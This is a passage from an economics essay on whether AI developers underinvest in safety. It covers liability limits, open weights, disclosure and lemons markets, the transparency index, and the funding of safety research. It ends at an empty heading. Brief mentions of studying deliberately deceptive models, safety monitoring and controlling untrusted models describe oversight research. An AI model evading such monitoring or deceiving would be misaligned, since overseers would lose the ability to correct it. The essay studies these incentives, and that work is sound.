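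Anthropic's weakness is instead its large commitments for computing capacity. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts, and Anthropic must pay about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that total commitments had risen to $895.4 billion in a later filing, against third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. If an accident drove customers away, victims seeking compensation would compete with suppliers for the same money.

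The largest disasters would still cause more harm than any developer could pay for. If preventing one expected death is worth $13 million, slightly below the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million, Anthropic's whole value of $1.5 trillion corresponds to about 115,000 deaths. Its shareholders would lose no more if ten times as many people died.

Having few assets can also encourage care, because victims can't claim money the company has already spent on safety. If a company has total assets A and an accident would take everything left, it minimises x + p(x)(A − x), where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending. A dollar of care then costs its owners only 1 − p(x) dollars. When the chance of an accident is 1 percent, the discount is one cent per dollar, so the effect hardly matters for rare disasters.

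Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main problem even in 2025. This is partly intuition, as Trout doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. The change in Anthropic's finances offers a better test. Its value rose 25-fold in under two years, while Alphabet could have paid $20 billion throughout. If inability to pay had made Anthropic less careful about disasters costing that much, its care should have risen faster than Alphabet's. Comparing the two companies helps to separate this effect from trends that affected both, such as more capable models.

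### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. They can then no longer monitor users, cut them off or withdraw the model. When someone misuses an altered copy, victims may struggle to trace the harm to the developer or persuade a court to blame the developer for it. This lowers L, so the economic model predicts that the developer will take less care.

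Weaker safeguards on open models would be poor evidence for this, though. Users can strip safeguards out of an open model, so a dollar spent on them prevents less harm than one spent on a closed model. Even a developer that paid for every accident might spend less on safeguards and more on deciding whether to release the weights at all. It would be fairer to compare how thoroughly developers test before release. Since nobody can recall an open model, a developer that paid for the harm would test it more thoroughly than a closed model of equal ability.

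OpenAI's conduct in 2025 goes against the prediction. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model the company already sold. But this was a well-known company's first big open release in years, so it may not be typical. Less prominent developers have less reputation to lose, so the prediction applies to them more strongly.

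### Why developers restrict their strongest models

Some developers limit who can buy their most dangerous models. If they paid nothing for harm to outsiders, they would sell to anyone who could afford them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes how Anthropic released one model under two names in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly be outsiders, and turning away customers costs money, so this is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which L is zero.

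Legal risk may partly explain why developers restrict their models. A developer that sold an attacker a tool it knew to be dangerous could face lawsuits or new regulation. If legal risk is the motive, developers should loosen restrictions where a statute shields them from claims. Reputation is another possible motive. It would explain the choice of restricted subjects well, because a cyberattack or an outbreak would make headlines and investigators might trace it to a particular model. Developers motivated by reputation should take much less care over harms that are gradual or hard to trace.

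Companies that care about their reputation also have a reason to conceal problems. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging details about both began to emerge. According to Trout, other nuclear plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. The episode suggests that a company protecting its own or its industry's reputation will spend money on preventing scandals as well as accidents.

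Developers may also care about strangers for their own sake. The model can allow for this by giving the harm that the developer doesn't pay for a weight, a, between 0 and 1:

x + p(x)[L + a(H − L)]

This is the original model when a is 0, and the developer takes the right amount of care regardless of the law when a is 1. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives some reason to think the company's weight is above zero. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. But Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce that balance, and the company's co-founders control 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as playing down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. A prospectus is written to attract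 investors, so the company may be more willing to make sacrifices than the document suggests, but the document gives outsiders little to rely on.

To tell whether developers act from conscience or to protect their reputation, an investigator could look for costly precautions against harms that nobody would trace to the developer. Without such evidence, restricted release shows that developers bear or care about some of the harm, but not how much.

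### Do developers share the risk of extinction?

One objection is that the externality argument fails for the worst harm AI could cause. In June 2024, *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) announced a donor guide from the charity Founders Pledge that likened AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, replied in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. He therefore found it unclear that they would have any reason to race dangerously if they were "fully rational and informed of all relevant facts". He thought the main problem was ignorance, because the effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict. If so, the problem calls for research into those effects rather than the tax that an externality might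 call for.

Barnett is right that the developer bears some of the risk, but its share is small. If a release carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and each life is valued at $13 million, the expected loss is $130 million for a developer's 1,000 staff (1,000 × 1% × $13 million) and about $44 trillion for 340 million Americans. Shareholders could also lose a company worth $1.5 trillion, which adds an expected loss of $15 billion. Together, staff and shareholders bear about 0.03 percent of the American loss and a smaller share of the world's. Under the formula in the numerical example, a developer facing only 0.03 percent of the loss would take about 2 percent of the right amount of care.

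The $44 trillion is more than the United States produces in a year, and people could not pay it. The value of a statistical life is meant for small risks to some people, not a risk shared by everyone. But a lower value per life would shrink the staff's loss in the same proportion, so the developer's share would be just as small.

A selfish individual developer could also know all the facts and still go ahead with a dangerous release. If a life is valued at $13 million, an employee who expects to gain $1 million from a release would accept a risk of death of up to 7.7 percent. Rich people usually pay more to avoid risk, but even an employee who valued survival ten times as highly would accept a risk of nearly 0.8 percent. At $13 million a life, the same risk to all Americans would cost them $34 trillion.

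Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar result with a formal model. In it, the developer suffers as much from the AI's external harm as each household does, and the unregulated outcome is still not the best one. For example, 1,000 households might each be willing to pay $100 for an AI model, with each user doing $1 of harm to every household and to the developer. The developer would sell to all of them because it would earn $100,000 and suffer only $1,000 of harm, but the households together would suffer $1 million. The developer sells whenever the price exceeds the harm one user does to it, but society gains only if the price exceeds the harm that user does to all households combined.

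There is some evidence that developers also underestimate the danger. Trout describes a "winner's curse", in which the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Founders of technology companies also tend to be optimistic and comfortable with risk. But in 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Altman has said the worst case is "lights out" for humanity, so both have clearly heard of the danger. They may still overrate their own ability to avoid it, which is harder to detect in public statements.

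An externality can also cause ignorance. In the household example, society gains from the sale only if each user does less than 10 cents of harm to each household. A test that could distinguish 5 cents of harm from $1 would therefore be valuable to the public, but worth nothing to the developer because it sells either way. Paying for research may fix the ignorance without changing the developer's decision, unless someone also holds the developer responsible for the harm.

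### Benefits that developers are not paid for

Developers also create benefits that other people enjoy without paying. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in US business kept only about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Taken alone, this suggests that companies innovate too little and governments should subsidise them.

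The care model assumes that care costs society the same as it costs the developer, which is true of testers' wages but not of delay. If AI developers keep 2.2 percent of the value they create, a delay that costs one of them $1 billion in profit costs society about $45 billion. If the delay would make a $10 trillion disaster less likely, society gains only if the probability falls by at least 0.45 percentage points. A developer that would pay a tenth of the damage would delay for a reduction of only 0.1 points, so it would be more cautious than is best for society.

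So a developer delays too little only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefits. If the risk is extinction, the developer would bear about 0.03 percent of the American loss and would delay far too little. If the risk is a moderate accident that it could pay for in full, it might delay too much, and restricted release could then keep useful models from people who would use them harmlessly. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy over half a century, and AI may differ. The public also loses little from one company's delay if a rival sells something nearly as good.

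A subsidy for innovation and a charge for harm can coexist because they affect different decisions. But the charge will make developers more careful only if it depends on risk. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on data centres' electricity would encourage companies to save electricity, and that its revenue could pay for oversight. The tax would not encourage more safety testing, however, because the bill would be the same with or without the testing.

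Guerreiro and colleagues examine two charges that do depend on harm. A charge imposed after the harm occurs fails when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A charge imposed beforehand avoids that problem, but to set it correctly the government has to know how likely the developer thinks the harm is. The developer has a reason to overstate that likelihood, presumably because a company that is already cautious would need a smaller charge to restrain it.

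## Testing the claim that buyers cannot judge safety

Advocates of AI rules often run three claims about information together:

- customers know less than developers about how safe a model is;
- governments know less than developers;
- nobody knows, developers included.

Only the claim about customers describes the market failure found in used-car sales, where sellers know more about quality than buyers do. A government's ignorance can still justify a duty to report to officials, like the one in California's frontier AI law. If nobody knows how safe a system is, a duty to disclose achieves little because developers have no private knowledge to reveal, and research or compulsory testing would do more.

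To find out whether developers know more about safety than buyers do or are equally ignorant, an investigator could check whether developers' unpublished test results predict later failures better than public information does. However, a developer may avoid running a test because it doesn't want a record of the result. The developer then doesn't know the result, but could find out by running the test.

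### How safe products can disappear

Akerlof's lemons argument works the same way for AI models as for cars. Suppose a business would pay up to $100 a month for a safe model and $40 for an unsafe one. The safe model costs $75 a month to supply and the unsafe one costs $30. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average value, which depends on the share of models that are safe, s:

price = s × $100 + (1 − s) × $40

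If half the models are safe, buyers offer $70. That doesn't cover the cost of a safe model, so careful developers leave the market or cut back on safety. Buyers then realise that only unsafe models are left and pay no more than $40. A safe model is worth $25 a month more than it costs to supply and an unsafe one only $10 more, so each buyer who ends up with an unsafe model instead of a safe one represents a loss of $15 a month in value.

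This market collapses only if fewer than about 58 percent of models are safe. If 80 percent are safe, buyers offer $88 and the careful developers stay. But even then, a safe model sells for no more than an unsafe one, which tempts developers to neglect safety.

A careful seller can pay for proof of quality. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts hiring third-party car inspectors among the costs of unequal information, so unequal information can be expensive even where the market still functions.

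### Why sellers might disclose anyway

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers might reveal their quality without a law requiring it, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four developers sell models that an informed buyer would value at $100, $80, $60 and $40, and that the differences come from safety. While all four are silent, buyers offer the average, $70. The safest developer can publish its test results and charge $100. Buyers then offer $60 for each of the other three, the average without the best model. The $80 developer gains by publishing too, which lowers the offer to $50, and then the $60 developer publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers can infer from its silence that its model is the least safe.

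Full voluntary disclosure requires that publishing costs little, that buyers can check the claims, and that buyers care about safety. If publishing costs each developer the equivalent of $15 a month, the best two still publish because they gain $30 and $20 before that cost, but the third would gain only $10 and stays silent. If publishing costs more than $30, nobody publishes. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, add that real sellers often disclose selectively or hide bad results in complicated documents.

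Anyone who says that buyers can't judge safety therefore has to explain why the safest developers haven't solved the problem themselves. If the claim is right, safer models should earn no price premium until buyers see results they trust. Careful developers should be seeking warranties, audits and certificates that set them apart. Incidents that reveal how safe a model is should affect sales, and probably share prices.

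### What developers publish

The best record of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build, test and distribute their main model. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 41 for 13 companies.

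Much of that fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the 2025 edition was the first to change the questions. Fifty-five were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Fourteen developers reported on themselves for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), but only seven did in 2025. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources, and those companies scored about half as much as the rest. Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

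For a buyer who wants a safe model, the index's answers about testing are more relevant than those about water use or organisation charts. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests.

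So unravelling seems to have started and then stopped. In theory, buyers should have assumed the worst about the silent companies, forcing those companies to publish. Google was one of them, yet its Gemini was the main assistant of 25 percent of American AI users in June 2026 (Zou, 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*). The comparison is loose because Google was selling newer models by then and may have published more about them.

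Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more. Their average score was 68, against about 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which probably raised their scores. But the other three companies that wrote their own reports (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged only 36, so this doesn't explain the whole gap. With so few companies, the gap could also be due to other differences between them.

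### Why developers might stay silent

Low disclosure fits the claim that buyers can't judge safety, but it also fits the claim that buyers don't care about safety. It could also mean that disclosure is too costly, or that developers see no point in making claims nobody can check.

The companies themselves mostly say that disclosure would harm their business. Anthropic's entry gives the protection of competitive advantages and intellectual property as the reason for not answering 27 of the 100 questions. Google argues that details of its computing use and model design could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. Wan and colleagues suggest that published risk results could also help injured customers sue. Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate such harms, so their explanations are weak evidence.

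Developers may also withhold information that is easy to compile. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that developers could immediately publish how much computing they used to train each model, since they already know the figure. Google objects that rivals would see it. A customer can't do much with the figure anyway, so a developer's failure to publish it is only weak evidence about customers' demand for safety.

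A better way to tell the explanations apart is to watch what buyers do after safety results appear, and to compare their response to a developer's own results with their response to results from an outsider they trust.

| Reason for silence | Sales after developers publish their own results | Sales after a trusted outsider publishes the results |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers don't care | No change | No change |
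| Buyers can't check the claims | No change | Shift towards safer models |
| Disclosure costs developers too much | Shift towards safer models | Shift towards safer models |

The data for such a test exist. *State of AI* (2026) analyses usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. An investigator could use this data to compare each model's usage before and after a safety ranking came out. Switching is easy enough for a shift to show up, at least among consumers. Zou found that four in five users had tried a second assistant and about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks. The test can still mislead if buyers never hear about the ranking, because usage would then stay flat even if they care about safety.

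### What buyers do with information they trust

Experiments cover parts of this test. Erlei and colleagues gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw which ones had earned an accuracy label. All of the good systems and a third of the bad ones had earned it.

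The label helped people avoid lemons, though it didn't make them use AI more often. When three of the ten systems were lemons, participants with the label got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten. With six lemons they got 0.8 more, and with nine there was no reliable gain. Buyers can evidently use even imperfect information if they trust it. But informed people don't always choose the better product. One group saw which system was good and still delegated only 58 percent of its decisions to AI.

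Participants without labels learned little about how common lemons were, even though they found out after each decision whether the answer was right. Dangerous failures are much rarer than wrong answers about hotel reviews, so buyers learn even less about them from experience. Suppose one model fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses and another once in 10,000. A buyer who tries each of them 100 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure from the worse model (0.999^100) and a 99 percent chance of seeing none from the better one. Customers can learn a lot from a trial period about what a model can do, but very little about rare dangers. They can roughly confirm the results of capability tests, which may be one reason developers publish those tests so readily.

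People also pay for protection when it is guaranteed. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. According to the paper, few real labels could offer such a guarantee. The result is evidence against the idea that buyers are indifferent to protection, and makes it more plausible that the obstacle is claims they cannot check.

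Zou, who works for a company called Profound, estimated how much AI users value privacy by asking 1,999 of them in America to choose between hypothetical subscription plans. The plans varied in price and in how the provider handled conversations. A promise that no human would read their conversations raised the chance that users chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar in price lowered it by about one point. Zou divided the first effect by the second to value the promise at $11.20 a month. By the same method, a promise not to train models on the conversations was worth $2.97.

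These answers were about hypothetical plans, and only 18 percent of the same users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, though more than 80 percent said they were concerned about how companies used their data. Ignorance may explain part of the gap, because about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know used more privacy tools, and knowing made more difference than a one-point rise in concern on a five-point scale. But people who already protect their privacy are more likely to look up the policy, so telling everyone else about it might have a smaller effect.

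None of these studies measures what people would pay for a lower chance of a serious accident. The closest is probably *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for an agent, but among those willing to pay, people with more trust didn't offer significantly more. If concern about safety works like low trust, worried customers don't buy at all, and a study that measures only what buyers pay will miss them.

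### Prices and promises

Expensive models seem safer. *Lumen-bench* (2026) measured how often models with access to software tools took harmful actions, and models in the most expensive of its four price bands had the lowest median rate. But expensive models are also more capable. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Customers may be paying for reasoning and getting safety as a by-product.

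Capability doesn't fully explain prices, since *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reports that open models cost 90 percent less than closed ones of the same intelligence. Some of that difference could be a premium for trust, but it could just as well reflect brand names, customer support or price competition among the many companies that can host the same open model.

An investigator could separate these influences by estimating

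price = a + b × capability + c × safety

for similar kinds of models, before and after a trusted outsider publishes safety results. If buyers can't judge safety but care about it, c should be near zero beforehand and rise afterwards. If they don't care, it should stay near zero. If they could judge safety all along, it should be positive from the start.

The lack of a price premium for safer AI would be weak evidence by itself that buyers cannot judge safety, because AI prices don't always follow quality even where customers can measure it. Companies that host the same open model charge similar list prices although their speed and reliability differ, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026).

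Contracts offer another way to test the claim. A promise to pay for harm costs a developer less if it expects few claims, so a careful developer can use one to distinguish itself from others. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe make promises of this kind when they indemnify business customers against copyright claims. Customers can infer something about copyright risk from these indemnities, but nothing about accidents, and a rich company might offer them just to win business. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish their terms of use, so an investigator could compare which harms each developer agrees to cover and up to what amount. If the developers with the best independent safety results also made the broadest promises, buyers could use the promises to judge safety without understanding the tests.

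The evidence from audits is mixed. Five of the 13 companies name the outsiders they hire to assess risks, which fits the prediction that careful sellers look for credible third parties to vouch for them. The other eight either don't hire any or don't tell customers about them.

### Incidents and share prices

An event study measures how investors react to news. The researcher estimates how a company's shares would have moved given the rest of the market, and subtracts that from what they did:

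abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a developer's shares fall 6 percent on the day of an accident when the market's movement would explain a fall of 1 percent, the abnormal return is −5 percent.

No event study of AI safety incidents seems to have appeared yet. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks instead at news about what AI agents can do. Around one such event in February 2026, share prices fell most at the companies whose revenue the technology threatened most directly. The result, which the paper calls exploratory, suggests that investors can tell companies apart when AI news arrives, but it isn't evidence that they care about safety.

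Researchers have plenty of incidents to study. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 reported in 2025. Share prices are harder to use, because Anthropic had none until November 2026 and an incident with one model is small beside the rest of Alphabet's business. A good study also needs reliable dates and agreement about which model was responsible. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms, and researchers could use its records for such a study.

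If only the developer involved loses customers, buyers have probably learned something about that developer. If customers leave every developer, they have learned something about the technology, as one would expect if nobody knew the risk. If neither sales nor the share price changes, buyers may have already known the risk, or they may not care. A fall in the share price without a fall in sales may only mean that investors expect lawsuits or new regulation, so sales data are more useful than share prices for testing whether buyers can judge safety.

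### What informed customers would still ignore

Suppose two models do the same work, and the safer one costs $20 a month more. The cheaper model causes an expected $5 of harm a month to the customer and $200 to people outside the transaction. A customer who knows all this still comes out $15 ahead by buying the cheaper model, while everyone together loses $185. Better information would protect outsiders only if the customer's own expected harm were more than $20, or if the customer cared enough about outsiders to pay the difference.

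Some customers are liable for harm their AI does to others. If a court would make a customer pay for damage its AI agent does to another company's systems, the customer bears that loss and has a reason to pay for safety information. Without liability, even a perfect safety label would leave the externality in place.

The experiments on willingness to pay leave this question open because they concern harm to the user, such as a leak of the user's own data. A more useful experiment would compare what people would pay to protect themselves from a harm with what they would pay to protect strangers from an equally large and likely one.

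Public information about safety can even make deliberate misuse easier. Someone planning a cyberattack wants a model with weak safeguards, and a public ranking of safeguards would help them find one.

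## Testing the claim that safety research is under-supplied

When a developer publishes a training method that makes models less likely to deceive users, its rivals can copy the method without paying, so published safety research is a public good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies the argument to training data that makes models safer, since each developer has a reason to wait for another to collect it.

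Suppose a safety project costs 10 and would be worth 7 to each of two firms.

| Who pays | Firm A's gain | Firm B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| B alone | 7 | −3 | 4 |
| Each pays half | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Neither firm will pay 10 for something worth 7 to it, so neither does the project, although together they would gain 4. They could split the cost, but each would gain more if the other paid the full cost.

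If only firm A could use the finding and it was worth the full 14 to A, A would pay for it. Under-supply should therefore be worst for basic findings that rivals can copy, and mild for research that is useful only for one company's systems.

A firm's incentive to fund research also depends on its market share. If the 14 is split in proportion to market share, a firm with 80 percent of the market gets 11.2 and does the project alone, while its small rival gets 2.8 without contributing. We should therefore expect larger firms to fund more research and smaller ones to free-ride.

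A firm can also keep its results secret and use them to win customers. If secrecy raises the value of the finding to the firm from 7 to 11, the firm does the project, but its rival's customers don't benefit. We would therefore expect companies with this problem to either hide their results or look for partners to share the cost.

The example counts only what the firms gain. If a project costs 20 and is worth 7 to each firm and 30 to the public, the firms won't fund it even together. This is the externality from third-party harm, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as the reason to expect companies to invest too little in research. An investigator who finds too little safety research still has to work out which of the two problems caused the shortfall.

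### Whether copying holds back safety research in particular

Trout gives the fullest version of the spillover argument in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. Economists find that ideas and algorithms leak to other companies more often than physical assets do, and AI safety research consists almost entirely of ideas. Companies also have to pay for basic research before anyone knows whether it will work. Trout accepts that companies have plenty of reason to refine established techniques, but worries that they will do too little exploratory work, such as designing AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety.

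This is inferred from how research usually works, not measured. The first *International AI Safety Report* noted in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

There is some evidence that other people use what companies publish. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability research than any of the universities. But most citations come from researchers, and a citation doesn't show how much money a finding saved a rival.

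The bigger difficulty is that the argument applies just as well to research that makes models more capable. Trout says that all AI research and development consists mainly of ideas, yet companies still fund it heavily. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Copying could still make total research spending too low, but it doesn't explain why safety would get a small share of that spending. The argument can explain the small share only if safety findings are easier to copy than other findings, or harder to profit from.

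The prediction about market share does poorly. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company that small should have left safety research to Google, but Anthropic became one of the most cited sources of it. Possible reasons include its founders' concern about AI risk and the hope of attracting staff and customers.

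### Research that improves the product

Some safety research makes a model more reliable or better at following instructions. Customers notice the improvement, so the company that does the research earns something from it even if rivals copy it later. If safety research is under-supplied because it is a public good, we should expect little under-supply of this kind.

AI companies publish a lot of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by topic. The largest group, 39 percent, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training. Researchers first developed this kind of training as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful, which gives companies a commercial reason to improve it.

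Strauss and colleagues' data allow a comparison between the companies and universities, which don't sell AI models. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks, and credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities published 3,578.

| Topic | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
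|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |

Companies were about twice as likely as universities to write about accuracy, which their customers care about, and about a third as likely to write about misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. The numbers are small, and a keyword search is a crude measure. The pattern also fits the externality explanation at least as well as the public-good explanation, because a rival can copy a paper on invented facts as easily as one on phishing.

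Competition could even produce too much research of this kind. If customers switch easily to the more reliable model, two developers may each spend 10 on the same project to take customers from each other, when one project would have been enough. Trout reports that economic models of product safety sometimes predict excessive care when products are close substitutes.

Safety research that improves a product can still be under-supplied if the company doing it sells to other businesses. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer whose AI several competing firms build into their own products. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. An agency that improves its own chatbot keeps the benefit and may take business from the other agencies, so the agencies generally invest more than would maximise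 the industry's profits. The developer's safety training helps every agency at once, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates, so it may invest too little. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

### Research on rare catastrophes

Customers rarely notice research that makes a catastrophe less likely, so a developer earns little from it even if nobody copies it. Delaney and colleagues' count partly fits this. Only one of the 80 papers involved building deliberately misbehaving models to study deception and test safeguards against it. None dealt mainly with the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, or with ways to limit the damage from a model that its developer can't trust. But the count stops in July 2024, when these fields were very new.

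But 24 percent of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. This is basic research, and Delaney and colleagues think publishing it raises relatively few problems. If copying were the main obstacle, it should have been among the most neglected subjects, but it was the second most common. Another 11 percent were about testing models for dangerous abilities.

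The rival explanation is that good researchers or promising ideas are scarce, so more money would achieve little. OpenAI's experience is evidence against this. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise, and that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with the team's work supported that account.

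So at least one team had researchers and ideas but not enough computing power. This doesn't show that fear of helping rivals caused the shortage. OpenAI may have preferred to use the computing power for products, or its managers may have thought the danger was remote.

### What developers spend

Company accounts show little about spending on safety. Epoch AI divides AI companies' costs into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety.

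More usefully, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

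You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, and the week in July was typical, safety's 6 percent would have cost about $600 million for the quarter. The real amount must be lower, because much of the computing served customers. The $600 million figure also leaves out salaries, which may matter more for safety research than for training large models.

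OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the model use it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a running cost rather than research spending. A rival can copy the method but has to pay for its own monitoring, so if the public-good argument is right, companies will fund monitoring more readily than basic research.

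Whether 6 percent is too low depends on what more safety research would achieve and what it would displace. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that some researchers have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's model assumes a starting share of 5 percent of all computing, a broader base than the one used for Anthropic's figure. In one scenario, the developer moves more computing from customers to safety research, especially early on, and customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise have received during the dangerous period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. These gains would justify a large sacrifice, but they depend on Gan's assumptions about the danger and about how well safety research works.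 Someone who accepts the model but thinks the risk is one in a million could be content with 5 percent.

Joint funding would be a clearer sign that companies recognise the problem in the two-firm example. Trout's model is car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. In AI, *OpenAI Watch*, a news digest, lists a $7.5 million increase in funding for The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute. That is about 0.04 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. One contribution doesn't show how much companies give in total, and they can also cooperate in other ways. Even a small total would be ambiguous evidence, because companies may see little to gain from sharing costs, or they may see a lot to gain but be unable to agree. Trout mentions distrust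 between competitors and the risk of breaking antitrust law as obstacles.

### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey that Trout cites, in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety research prioritised more. In October 2023 the team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 replied, 15 percent of those reached. The invitations were vague about the subject so that people worried about AI would not be more likely to answer. A random 1,329 of the respondents got the question about safety research.

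Fewer respondents answered "much more" when the question mentioned biased decisions, and Trout took this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the answers to the two versions of the question, so the survey doesn't support that conclusion.

Even the 70 percent is weak evidence of under-supply. The question didn't mention cost or what society should do less of, and people who would like more of something may not want to give up anything for it. More than half of respondents called the alignment problem, the difficulty of making advanced AI do what people want, very important or one of the most important problems in the field. But when asked to compare it with other problems in AI, respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

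The question also asked about change from the current level of priority, so the answers can stay the same while that level rises. An earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found 68 percent in favour of more priority, compared with 47 percent in 2016, although the surveys defined safety differently. The field has grown quickly, so respondents in 2023 were judging a smaller one than today's. At the research venues it covers, *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent.

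Above all, researchers' opinions don't help to choose between explanations for a shortage of safety research. Researchers would want more of it whether companies feared helping their rivals, ignored harm to outsiders, or underestimated the danger. A better survey would ask respondents to divide a fixed research budget and to say what the next $100 million of safety research would achieve.

### Why companies give safety research away

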